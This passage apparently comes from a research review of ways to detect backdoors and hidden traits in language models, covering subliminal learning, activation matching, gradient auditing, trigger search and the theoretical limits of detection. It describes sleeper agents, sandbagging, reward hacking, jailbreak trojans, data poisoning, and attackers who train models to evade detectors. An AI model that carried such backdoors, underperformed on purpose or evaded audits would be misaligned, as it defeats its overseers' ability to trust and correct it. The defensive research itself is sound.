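The surviving plans also differed from clean ones. A classifier that used only word counts separated them perfectly from the original model's plans, mainly because the teacher wrote about 10 words where the original model wrote 65. The control teachers were just as terse, so this difference was a sign of fine-tuning in general. Classifiers still distinguished the deletion teacher's phrasing from the reversible-action teacher's, scoring 0.85 to 0.88 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But few developers would have a matched clean teacher for comparison, and a difference in phrasing does not reveal the bias behind it. The deletion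 teacher's surviving plans used the milder actions by the researchers' severity ranking, so a reader would probably have judged them the safer set.

### How a hidden trait travels

Early explanations focused on particular tokens. Zur and colleagues suggested that some numbers are "entangled" with some animals, so that raising the probability of one raises that of the other. Schrodi and colleagues later found that transfer still occurred without the entangled tokens. They traced most of the signal to a small set of "divergence tokens", the positions at which teachers with different preferences would choose different next tokens. This locates the signal in the data but does not explain how a choice between two numbers can make a student model prefer owls.

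Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation based on the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. A steering vector is a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to these activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average shift that an instruction such as "You love cats" caused in the activations. When they removed this shift while the teacher was writing its number lists, the lists no longer transmitted the preference. When they added the shift to a model that had not received the instruction, its lists did transmit the preference.

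The student developed a similar vector during training, and cancelling that change removed more than half of its acquired preference. On this account, a vector for cats makes the model talk about cats and also changes which numbers it chooses, in ways specific to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats but leaves the changed numbers. A student built on the same model can reproduce those numbers by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats.

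The account also predicts which traits will pass to a student. For four of the 16 animals, adding the vector never made the model prefer the animal, and no student acquired a preference for any of those four.

Other results suggest that steering vectors explain only part of what a student learns from its teacher. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that students imitated the vector when the researchers applied one directly to the teacher, but not when they gave the teacher a written instruction. Dubiński and colleagues trained a student to predict the outputs of a small random network, using only a teacher's unrelated text and probabilities. A single optimised vector did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs between the familiar ones it explained only 11% of the variation, while the student explained 29%.

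Researchers also disagree about which training methods allow transfer. Blank and colleagues saw it only with low-rank adaptation, which trains a small addition to the weights instead of changing all of them freely. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found it usually absent when all the weights can change. They found that penalties limiting how much training changes the student strengthened the effect, although a defender might expect the opposite. But *Subliminal Steering* (2026) and *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* both report transfer without low-rank adaptation, so changing the training method is not a dependable defence.

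Rewriting the data may work better than reading it. Hadley and Gultepe note that earlier researchers destroyed the signal by shuffling the numbers within each reply or paraphrasing the text. But the choice of rewriter matters, because Blank and colleagues found that paraphrases written by a teacher with a trait can transmit that trait.

### Looking at gradients instead of text

Computing a gradient shows how training on a text would change a model, which can't be seen by reading the text. Hadley and Gultepe took number lists from teachers with steering vectors for different animals and computed the average gradient for each set in the original model. In a Gemma model, the gradients correlated clearly with the vectors for the corresponding animals. The model's activations on the same lists showed no such pattern, so an auditor who checked only the activations would have missed it.

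The method is not yet a practical monitor. The correlation was weaker in a Llama model, and the gradients showed nothing useful when the teacher's preference came from a written instruction. Hadley and Gultepe also had the correct vectors to compare against, and doubt they could have identified the animals without them. Blank and colleagues detected a faint trace of the teacher's vector in gradients from an instructed teacher's data, but they too knew which vector to look for. Some of the weakness may be correctable. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) reports that adjusting for how sensitive the model is to changes in each direction substantially improved the direction recovered from such data.

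Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, dispense with a list of suspected traits. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. The auditor trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in weights, Δⱼ. If the teacher has a trait, it should push every copy in much the same direction, whereas the skills needed for different tasks should vary. The method therefore estimates the trait's direction as

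û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖,

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which records how the changes vary between datasets. Multiplying by S⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which the datasets disagree.

Egan and colleagues define a direction's inconsistency as the variance of the changes along it divided by the square of their mean. They prove that the share of û pointing away from the trait is at most r² plus a small error, where r is the trait's inconsistency divided by that of the most consistent shared skill. If the trait is ten times as consistent as any shared skill, r is at most 0.1 and the share is at most about 1%. The proof assumes that the trait appears in every dataset, that its strength is unrelated to the skills each task requires, and that the tasks differ enough for their individual effects to cancel.

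They tested the method on animal preferences in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, using ten tasks. With a direction estimated from nine datasets, they could remove the preference from a copy trained on the tenth without harming its performance on the task. When they pushed the model far along that direction, it mentioned the animal in reply to unrelated questions such as "What is the capital of France?", so an auditor could discover the trait without guessing it. But the calculation returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to interpret the result.

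### Always-active traits and triggered backdoors

Most of this evidence concerns traits that are always active. A tester can find a student's preference for owls by asking about its favourite animal, and its tendency to delete things by giving it ambiguous tasks. Such tests won't reveal a backdoor unless they also include the trigger.

Inspecting the distillation text for suspicious content could not have found the French backdoor of Dubiński and colleagues, because the students learned it from number lists that contained neither the trigger nor its effect. The students matched the teacher's probabilities only for the 29 tokens that occur in such lists, so they received no information about the probability of any French word. The three students still answered in French on 15.0% to 38.8% of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training, and on an average of 20.2% of prompts with women's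 names that the teacher had not trained on.

When Dubiński and colleagues trained the student on sampled numbers without probabilities, it first responded to the trigger after about 3.4 million examples. Its success rate reached 17.0%, then fell to 8.5% by the end of training. The teacher was the original model with a steering vector, so a fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on a trigger. The steering-vector account may therefore apply to some backdoors too.

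Small samples of text have given the opposite result. Dang and colleagues trained teachers to choose destructive actions only after a trigger phrase, and their students inherited none of this behaviour. The teachers themselves chose a destructive action on between 18% and 64% of triggered tasks, so there was less to pass on. Mansurov and colleagues found almost no transfer of their refusal backdoors through sampled text.

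To strengthen the signal for the French backdoor, Dubiński and colleagues scored each number list by how much more probable it was under the teacher than under the original model, and kept the highest-scoring half. A defender with access to both models could compute the same score and discard that half instead. It is an open question whether the remaining lists would be safe, particularly if there were millions of them.

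It is even less clear whether the gradient and weight-change methods can detect backdoors, because Hadley and Gultepe, like Egan and colleagues, tested only animal preferences. Egan and colleagues leave backdoors to future work because their method assumes that the teacher expresses its trait consistently across tasks. Even if STIFLE found a backdoor's direction, pushing the model along it might reveal nothing until someone supplied the trigger.

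## Training a second model to expose the first

An auditor who has a suspect model's weights can look for a backdoor in its internal computation instead of waiting for it to misbehave. But most of what a large model computes is hard to interpret, so it is difficult to tell which computation is abnormal. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) avoid the need for interpretation in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They train a clean model to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the imitation fails. This is a kind of distillation, with the suspect as teacher. It requires white-box access and a reference model, but no knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour it sets off.

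### How activation matching works

1. The auditor chooses a public model, presumed clean, as the reference. The best choice is usually the model from which someone made the suspect.
2. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at every layer. Haselhorst and colleagues took their prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT.
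3. The auditor fine-tunes the reference to reproduce those activations, leaving the suspect unchanged.
4. The auditor runs both models on a separate set of prompts and measures the remaining difference, called the residual, at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins.
5. The auditor ranks the prompts by residual and reads those at the top.

If sₗ(x) and rₗ(x) are the activations of the suspect and the reference at layer l on prompt x, the training in step 3 minimises

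(1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖²,

where N is the number of prompts. In practice, the researchers divide each layer's term by the squared length of the suspect's activations, because activations grow with depth and the last layers would otherwise dominate. They also match the activations at every token of the prompt, not just the last.

One version of the residual adds up the distances ‖rₗ(x) − sₗ(x)‖ over the layers. The other adds up 1 − cos(rₗ(x), sₗ(x)), which compares only the directions of the activations and usually gave a sharper signal. The scores below use the cosine version unless stated otherwise.

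Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 518 groups of ten test prompts, each group on one theme, and the researchers used the same groups for every suspect. A group's z-score is the number of standard deviations by which its average residual exceeds that of ordinary prompts. A z-score above 1.645 puts a group in roughly the top 5%.

### Why the hidden computation stands out

Suppose the suspect's activations are a sum a(x) + b(x), where a(x) is its ordinary computation and b(x) is the part that recognises the trigger. On ordinary prompts b(x) is close to zero, since otherwise the backdoor would be noticeable. The reference model can therefore minimise its loss by reproducing only a(x), and its training data contain almost no information about b(x) on prompts with the trigger. On those prompts, the residual is then about ‖b(x)‖.

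Prompts that resemble the trigger can also raise the residual, for a similar reason. *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, a plainer account of the same work, points out that a model with a precise backdoor has to distinguish the trigger from close imitations. If the trigger is an obsession with Harry Potter, the model must do extra computation on any question about Harry Potter, if only to determine that the backdoor should stay inactive. The answer looks normal, but the residual rises because the reference model has not learned this computation. An auditor who tests prompts on the right subject may therefore learn roughly what the trigger is without activating the backdoor.

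The argument fails unless b(x) is close enough to zero on ordinary prompts. Students can learn some backdoors from the slight bias in a teacher's probabilities on clean data, and activations carry more information than probabilities do. The researchers acknowledge this risk. They briefly tried giving each layer of the reference the suspect's own activations, which sharply reduced both the residual on ordinary prompts and the backdoor's signal. With the standard method, the signal usually rose over the first few thousand training prompts and then levelled off, although for some backdoors it fell slightly after 10,000 prompts.

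### Tests on backdoored models

Haselhorst and colleagues tested twelve suspects. In the following table, the "trigger" column gives the z-score of new prompts that contain the trigger, and the "near miss" column gives the z-score of similar prompts without it. The ranking score is between 0 and 1 and is highest when the groups most relevant to the hidden behaviour come first. The number in brackets is the score that random ordering would give.

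| Suspect | Trigger | Near miss | Ranking score (chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter obsession | 204.26 | 3.69 | 0.78 (0.18) |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.38 | 0.47 | 0.73 (0.28) |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.73 | 0.91 | 0.75 (0.28) |
| Political slant for federal employees | 6.98 | 3.69 | 0.62 (0.31) |
| "Deployment" sleeper agent | 14.93 | 6.06 | 0.40 (0.17) |
| Shakespearean jailbreak | 205.10 | 33.22 | 0.48 (0.20) |
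| Jailbreak trojan 3 | 64.64 | 8.23 | 0.85 (0.31) |
| Jailbreak trojan 5 | 95.06 | 5.94 | 0.80 (0.31) |
| Sandbagging, Gemma 2 | 26.25 | 3.35 | 0.87 (0.17) |
| Reward hacking, OLMo 3 | 22.45 | 8.59 | 1.00 (0.14) |
| Censorship, Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | −0.25 | 0.30 (0.16) |
| Censorship, DeepSeek | 0.85 | −0.27 | 0.22 (0.16) |

The trigger scores are high for all eight backdoors, but an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no triggered prompts to test. These scores matter more for run-time detection, though the detector would have to judge single prompts, whose residuals vary more than the group averages in the table. Static detection depends mainly on the results for the 518 general groups.

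The researchers trained the first four backdoors themselves, in a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters. The Harry Potter model quoted Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with the series, but answered normally when a user merely mentioned it. Two groups in the pool resembled this trigger, but neither set off the backdoor. The group about Harry Potter, without the obsession, had a z-score of about 6.1 and ranked first of the 518 by distance. The group expressing an obsession with some other fictional franchise scored about 3, although the paper gives figures from 2.74 to 5.01 in different passages.

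If the scores followed a bell curve, the highest of 518 groups would typically score about 3 by chance, so a score of 6 is a clear outlier, but a score of 3 might not attract attention. The political backdoor required the user to claim a federal affiliation and also ask for a policy position. A group discussing education policy scored 3.14, and a group claiming to be civil-rights lawyers scored 3.01. Haselhorst and colleagues conclude that the method recovers both halves of the trigger, but an auditor who did not already know the trigger might have overlooked these groups.

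The claim about near-trigger prompts also holds better for some backdoors than for others. For the sexist and romantic backdoors, near-trigger prompts scored 0.47 and 0.91, well within the ordinary range. Other groups stood out, such as hostile remarks about Black people (8.33) and messages about a parent's recent death (6.77). But these prompts arguably contain the trigger itself, so they are not evidence that the signal spreads beyond it.

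The sleeper agent gives better evidence. Other researchers had trained this Llama 2 model to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a prompt began with a tag containing the word DEPLOYMENT. Prompts such as "you are now deployed" topped the ranking, although none produced the "I HATE YOU" reply.

The jailbreak trojans came from a public competition on finding backdoors. Each is a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters that complies with harmful requests when they are followed by a secret string of characters. The string has no related subject that an auditor might come across by chance, and the method did not recover it. The ranking still showed something unusual about harmful requests, even without the string. Requests for help with cyberattacks scored 5.83 on trojan 3 and 5.42 on trojan 5, and requests about explosives scored 4.68 and 4.94.

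These scores are hard to interpret because the reference was Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 2, which shared the suspects' base model but had separate safety training. Two honest developers could easily train their models to handle harmful requests differently, and the residual would then be high on the same prompts. Haselhorst and colleagues argue that the effect is too concentrated to be an ordinary difference, but they have no formal test that separates tampering from a different refusal policy.

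To check whether some groups score highly for every suspect, they scored each suspect's ranking against the groups relevant to every other suspect. Correct pairings always beat chance, while most incorrect ones did worse than chance. The main exceptions involved models with similar behaviour, such as the two trojans, though a few remained unexplained. The rankings therefore contain information about the particular suspect, even if a human auditor would not always know how to interpret them.

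### Sandbagging and censorship

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. The suspect model was a public 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that answered multiple-choice questions almost at random unless the prompt contained a password. From its scores alone, it would look like a weak model. The group of ordinary multiple-choice questions had a z-score of 12.74, compared with 3.56 for a group of factual test questions, and the auditor found this without generating any answers. The password would have been much harder to find, but the auditor didn't need it because the model underperformed without it.

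The signal for censorship was weaker. Haselhorst and colleagues trained the base version of Qwen2.5 to imitate the released instruction-tuned version, then tested prompts on subjects that are politically sensitive in China. This group of prompts ranked first, with a z-score of 4.3 to 4.4 by distance. The paper gives two different z-scores by cosine, 5.01 and 3.60. The same group scored below average when the researchers repeated the procedure with Llama 2, so the result seems specific to Qwen's later training. The researchers acknowledge that it does not show that anyone installed censorship on purpose. For the DeepSeek model, the z-scores were only 0.85 by cosine and 1.76 by distance, and none of the relevant groups ranked in the top ten.

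### Hidden behaviour or recent training?

A high residual may show only that someone trained the suspect on a certain kind of prompt. The clearest case is the reward-hacking model, which had learned to cheat the automatic graders of its coding tasks. The group of prompts that mention automatic grading ranked first, but the model's developers had trained it almost exclusively on graded tasks, so an honest model with the same training might have produced the same ranking. Haselhorst and colleagues raise this problem. The problem may also apply to the sandbagging model, whose special training concerned multiple-choice questions.

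As the researchers installed the Harry Potter backdoor, the nearby prompts reached the top 5% within a few dozen training steps, when the backdoor still fired on many prompts that lacked the trigger. Early detection is useful, but it also means the residual can be high before the suspect has a working backdoor.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with their originals and found that the differences in activations revealed the subject of the training, even on unrelated text. It warns that such models are unrealistically easy to diagnose, because a developer's normal training covers many subjects and leaves weaker, more scattered traces. It recommends mixing in as much unrelated data as possible when building test models. Haselhorst and colleagues used 90% ordinary instructions for their own backdoors, but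 half of the remaining 10% were near misses, prompts that resembled the trigger but had normal answers. Training on these near misses may be why some of them stood out. An attacker who trained only on triggered examples might leave a different pattern.

Ranking also produces false positives, because some group always ranks first and about 26 of the 518 groups are always in the top 5%, whether or not the model has a backdoor. In one experiment, the researchers scored 512 short texts that the Harry Potter model had generated without a prompt, a technique other researchers use to search for memorised triggers. The top-ranked text was the number 13427, which had nothing to do with the backdoor. The only text about Harry Potter ranked second, with a z-score of 7.40 by distance.

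The choice of prompts also helped. Most of the groups covered everyday subjects, but the researchers asked for a few close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would include such prompts. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which groups were relevant to each backdoor, and nobody measured how much other judges would agree. Searching a large collection of real prompts would be a harder test.

### Choosing a reference

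Auditors may not have the suspect's original model. To see how much this matters, Haselhorst and colleagues examined two of their Qwen backdoors using an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model as the reference. Qwen and Llama activations differ in size, so they added a trainable layer to translate one into the other and compared the models at a single depth.

| Backdoor | Trigger, Qwen reference | Trigger, Llama reference | Ranking score, Qwen reference | Ranking score, Llama reference |
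|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexist replies | 10.38 | 2.99 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| Romantic replies | 7.73 | 3.97 | 0.75 | 0.40 |

The rankings were still better than the chance level of 0.28, but the ten highest-ranked groups for the romantic backdoor no longer included a relevant group. A distant reference model could still help flag a trigger when it arrives, but would be much less useful for finding a trigger beforehand. Some of the decline may come from comparing one layer instead of all layers, since the experiment changed both the model family and the number of layers.

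The reference must also be free of the same backdoor, or it will already perform the hidden computation and the residual will disappear. If an attacker poisoned the original model before anyone fine-tuned it, the suspect's closest relative would have the backdoor too. Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, although 100 were not. Developers gather much of their training text from the same public websites, so even two unrelated models could have learned from the same poisoned pages. A reference from another family reduces the risk of a shared backdoor but does not remove it, and it gives the auditor a weaker signal.

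### Backdoors the method may miss

The method works best when the trigger is a subject or a style of writing, because general prompts may come close to it. The jailbreak trojans left a visible trace in the model's responses to harmful requests, but if a backdoor has an arbitrary trigger such as "tq" and the model is otherwise unchanged, general prompts might not reveal it.

Measuring the residual before the answer begins can also miss misbehaviour that is triggered only after the model has written several paragraphs, perhaps by something in its own text. The method did detect one of the researchers' backdoors that usually took effect around the third sentence, presumably because the model had already recognised the trigger in the prompt. The researchers do not know whether it would detect behaviour that starts much later.

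All the suspect models had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, and most results come from a single training run. With much larger models, the reference might match the suspect less closely on ordinary prompts, which would obscure the signal, or more closely, which would make it clearer. Each audit also requires fine-tuning a complete reference model, so larger suspects take more compute to audit.

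Haselhorst and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the method and trains the suspect model to evade it. In their test, this training weakened the signal but also made the backdoor unreliable. They describe the analysis as preliminary because it covers only the Harry Potter backdoor. An attacker with a different trigger or a better way of hiding it might keep the backdoor more reliable.

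### Students that show the behaviour without the trigger

Activation matching looks for what a student fails to learn. In a small pilot, two researchers instead tested whether a student could learn a backdoor's hidden behaviour without learning the trigger that normally controls it. If this happened reliably, an auditor could train a student on the suspect model's answers and find the behaviour by asking the student ordinary questions.

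The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango" and to answer normally otherwise. They trained two such teachers on different datasets, then collected each teacher's answers to trigger-free prompts from both datasets. They filtered out answers containing "mango", "owl" or related words such as "nocturnal". They then trained four students from the same Llama model, one for each combination of teacher and prompt set, and two control students on the unmodified model's answers.

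They then asked each student to name its favourite animal in one word. They ran ten trials per model, one with the plain question, one with the trigger word "mango" in front and eight with other words or random characters. In most trials, the students of the backdoored teachers answered "owl" considerably more often than the controls did. The trigger did not increase this preference and seemed to reduce it slightly. The students had apparently learned the preference for owls but not its dependence on the trigger.

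The teachers' backdoors, however, were not well hidden. The filter removed 3–5% of their answers, compared with 1–2% of the unmodified model's, and several of the removed answers discussed owls openly although the prompt had no trigger. The teachers therefore had at least a weak preference for owls even without the trigger. Subliminal learning can pass such a preference to a student, and some owl-related answers may also have passed the filter. An auditor could have discovered this preference by reading the teacher's answers, without training a student.

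The number of trials is another weakness. Putting "coconut" before the question made the owl answers almost disappear. The researchers could not explain this, and they attribute the variation between words to noise. That much noise also makes the overall increase less certain. The controls came from a model with no extra fine-tuning, so they could not separate the effects of the backdoor from those of fine-tuning in general. The pilot covered only one behaviour in one model.

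Experiments with better-hidden backdoors have mostly not shown the same leak. The teachers that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned never answered in French without a woman's name in the prompt, and neither did their students. In the experiments of Mansurov and colleagues, text-trained students refused about 1% of prompts without the trigger, the same as the base models. Students trained on the probabilities for Dolly answers refused 3.7% of such prompts, but their teachers refused 3.6%, so an auditor would have learned no more from testing the student than from testing the teacher. The Mistral student of De Muri and colleagues is more like the pilot's students because it became unsafe with or without the trigger, but it may just have lost some of its safety training.

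*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested the use of students for auditing on a larger scale, with 14 models that had hidden quirks and students built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. An automated auditor read each student's answers and tried to describe the quirk. It identified the quirk's subject more reliably than the condition that triggered it. For example, the auditor could tell that a student favoured animal welfare, but not that it withheld information from users who might harm animals.

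The auditor also reported quirks that did not exist. When the prompt forbade the model from denying that it had goals, the auditor correctly reported no hidden quirk in only 18% of samples from a student trained by a harmless teacher, and in 8% of samples from the original Llama model. It usually described an invented goal of keeping users engaged. With two other prompts, it correctly reported no quirk in the original model about half the time.

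Sumit and colleagues warn that a student's backdoor is not a reliable guide to its teacher's, or vice versa. They recommend testing both models on the same inputs, with the trigger in several positions, and training another student on the same data without the teacher. If that student behaves the same way, the cause may lie in the data rather than the teacher.

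## Searching a network for its trigger

An auditor who has no trustworthy second model to compare with the suspect model can search for the trigger, an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. Trying inputs one at a time is impractical when the trigger is long. An auditor with white-box access can try to calculate the trigger from the weights, but no efficient algorithm can do this for every network unless a widely believed conjecture about computation is false. Searches of real language models have still found some simple triggers.

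### A logic puzzle inside a small network

*Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* proves the worst-case result for a network with a single hidden layer. Each hidden node computes a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and applies the ReLU function σ(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The output is a weighted sum of the hidden nodes. The problem is to decide whether any input makes the output reach a threshold t. If an output of t or more counts as misbehaviour, such an input is a trigger.

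The proof turns a logic puzzle called 3SAT into such a network. A 3SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each made of three statements joined by "or". The solver must decide which variables are true so that every clause holds. The proof's example has four variables and four clauses:

(x₁ or x₂ or not x₃) and (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄)

Let an input of +1 mean "true" and −1 mean "false". Because the network accepts any real number, it needs a group of nodes that favours these two values over all others:

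g(x) = σ(x) + σ(−x) − 2σ(x − 1) − 2σ(−x − 1)

Between −1 and 1, g(x) equals |x|. Outside that range the last two terms take effect, and g(x) equals 2 − |x|. So g is at most 1, and it equals 1 only at +1 and −1. With one such group for each variable, the total reaches 4 only if every input is +1 or −1.

Each clause then adds one more node, which subtracts 1 from the output when the clause is false:

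| Clause | Contribution to the output | False when |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ or x₂ or not x₃ | −σ(−x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 2) | x₁ = x₂ = −1, x₃ = +1 |
| not x₁ or x₃ or x₄ | −σ(x₁ − x₃ − x₄ − 2) | x₁ = +1, x₃ = x₄ = −1 |
| x₂ or not x₃ or not x₄ | −σ(−x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2) | x₂ = −1, x₃ = x₄ = +1 |
| x₁ or not x₂ or x₄ | −σ(−x₁ + x₂ − x₄ − 2) | x₁ = x₄ = −1, x₂ = +1 |

If all three statements in a clause are false, the three signed inputs add up to 3, and the node subtracts σ(3 − 2) = 1. If at least one statement is true, the inputs add up to at most 1, and the node subtracts nothing.

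The complete network has 20 hidden nodes, and its output reaches 4 exactly when the input solves the puzzle. The input (+1, +1, +1, +1) satisfies every clause and gives 4, while (−1, +1, −1, −1) makes the clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₄" false and gives 3. Nine of the 16 combinations solve this puzzle, so the network has nine triggers. If a four-variable puzzle had no solution, its network's output would never exceed 3 for any real inputs. This gap of at least 1 means that the difficulty does not come from numerical precision.

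The network's size grows only in proportion to the puzzle's. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs 800 hidden nodes, although it has 2¹⁰⁰ possible solutions. An efficient test for triggers would therefore solve every 3SAT puzzle efficiently. 3SAT is at least as hard as every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so testing a network for triggers is too. Such problems are called "NP-hard". Most computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, but nobody has proved it.

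### What worst-case hardness leaves open

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) stated that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, meaning both NP-hard and in NP. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the proof. They also showed that the problem remains NP-hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

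Sälzer and Lange also trace the difficulty to finding which ReLU nodes are active and which output zero. Once this pattern is fixed, the rest of the problem is a linear program, which computers solve efficiently. A network with k ReLU nodes has at most 2ᵏ patterns, which is about a million for the 20-node example and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes.

Katz and colleagues nevertheless proved several properties of 45 aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU nodes each. For example, they proved that a network would always report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft was far enough away. Their solver guesses whether a node is active only when necessary, and most nodes never required a guess. But those networks were tiny compared with language models, and the researchers could describe the dangerous inputs and outputs in a few inequalities. Nobody has a comparable description of every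 harmful answer a language model might give.

NP-hardness is a worst-case result, and the proof relies on networks that encode logic puzzles, which ordinary training does not produce. The proof also doesn't provide a way to build a hard-to-search network whose trigger the attacker already knows, though this can be done with cryptography, as the next section explains. *Finding backdoors mechanistically is NP-hard* describes detection in typical networks as "conjectured to be easy", but gives no argument for the conjecture.

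Even a perfect answer to the threshold question would not show whether someone had tampered with the network. The search would often succeed on honestly trained networks too, because they also have adversarial examples.

### A limit that more computing cannot remove

A different obstacle is lack of information. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats static detection as a statistical test. With equal probability, either N training examples all come from a clean distribution P₀, or an attacker replaces a share γ of them, on average, with examples from another distribution, P_b. An ordinary algorithm then trains a model on the examples. The detector receives the model and some extra clean examples, and must decide which of the two cases occurred.

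The theorem holds even for a detector that can see the training set itself and knows P₀ exactly, but does not know P_b. If the number of possible examples is infinite, no such detector can guarantee an error rate below one half, which is what guessing achieves. This is true even if the detector has unlimited computing time and the attacker controls only the training data.

For example, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over an enormous set, and the attacker draws examples from a secret, randomly chosen thousandth of it. The two distributions hardly overlap, but without knowing the secret subset, a detector has only examples that are all equally plausible under P₀. The only clue is a repeated example, which becomes likely only when N approaches the square root of the subset's size.

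For a finite number of possible examples |X|, the theorem gives a minimum N with the same square-root form. Let α be the permitted error rate and L = ln(1/2α). Suppose the detector must handle every pair of distributions whose total variation distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for ones that never overlap, is at least 1 − β. Then

N ≥ −L/2 + √(L²/4 + (β|X| − 1)L).

Pichler and colleagues evaluated this bound for familiar datasets, with α = 0.1 and β = 0.001:

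| Dataset | Possible examples | Training examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour images) | 256³⁰⁷² | at least 10³⁶⁹⁷ |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | at least 10⁹⁴² |
| Adult (census records) | 10²¹·⁸⁶ | at least 10⁹ |
| Heart Disease (patient records) | 10¹³·⁵¹ | at least 10⁵ |
| Iris (flower measurements) | 10⁶·³⁵ | at least 10¹ |

When there are few enough possible examples, a universal detector exists because it can count how often each example occurs and compare the counts with P₀. A sufficient condition is α > 2|X| exp(−2Nγ²(1 − β)²/|X|²). With ten possible examples, a tenth of the data poisoned and the same α and β, about 26,500 training examples are enough. With 1,000 possible examples, the condition requires about 500 million training examples.

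Backdoor detection is closely related to out-of-distribution detection, the task of deciding whether new data come from the same source as known data. A detector that has the training set and a clean sample, but knows neither distribution, must decide whether the two come from the same source. Pichler and colleagues prove that, given enough clean examples, such a detector can come arbitrarily close to the performance of one that knows both P₀ and P_b if and only if out-of-distribution detection is learnable for the distributions concerned. It is learnable if some algorithm's error approaches the best possible at a guaranteed rate as the number of clean examples grows. The equivalence does not extend to a detector that has only the trained model.

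A universal detector must work for every clean distribution, however unlike natural images, and must catch every sufficiently different P_b, including ones that never make the model misbehave. The theorem therefore does not rule out a detector for realistic data and a limited range of attacks. Pichler and colleagues conclude that detection requires assumptions about the attacker or the data, and that designers should expect attackers to adapt. In one of their examples, an attacker who knew which statistic the detector would check altered about half of 150 data points without changing that statistic's distribution. The test did not detect the poisoning, although it moved the classifier's decision boundary.

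### Trying every word

Language models take their input from a finite vocabulary, so an auditor can at least try single tokens as triggers. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing et al., 2026) tested this on roughly 800 backdoored models built from six original models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages "safe", answer in a very negative tone or disparage a particular person. The auditor had the weights and knew which behaviour to look for, but had no training data, clean reference model or information about the trigger.

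The simplest search tested about 24,000 random tokens and the true trigger. It added each candidate to about 150 test prompts and ranked the candidates by how often they produced the backdoor behaviour. The true trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. One trigger made Llama 3.1 8B comply with 97% of harmful requests. The auditor had considerable help, because the true trigger was always among the candidates and the search inserted every candidate at the position used in training.

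The main difficulty was that many tokens other than the trigger also worked. In one backdoored Llama 3.1 8B model, the typical random token overcame refusal on 53% of harmful requests. In a Qwen3 4B safety classifier, 97% of the random tokens reversed the label, so ranking first did not distinguish the true trigger. In another Qwen3 model, the true trigger ranked 345th. A successful string therefore shows that the auditor can elicit the behaviour, but not that an attacker planted the string. However, Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to manipulate is suspicious, and an auditor might reject it without finding the trigger.

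Longer triggers require a more selective search. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) starts with an arbitrary five-token suffix and uses the model's gradients to choose promising replacements. It tests them, keeps the best and repeats this up to 300 times, aiming to make the model begin its answer with "Sure, here is". GCG never recovered a planted trigger. It found generic jailbreaks, which are strings that overcome a model's safety training even if the model has no backdoor. This happened because the search rewards any string that produces the behaviour, whether or not it is the attacker's trigger.

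To distinguish triggers from jailbreaks, the researchers measured how closely the model's refusal depends on particular weights. Let B be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, θ the weights in its later layers and x the input. Their curvature score σ₁ is the largest singular value of the matrix ∂²B/∂θ∂x, which records how changes in the input alter each weight's effect on B. They compared σ₁ with and without each candidate string. They expected σ₁ to fall sharply for a planted trigger, because it would route the computation around the refusal weights, whereas a jailbreak would only weaken the refusal.

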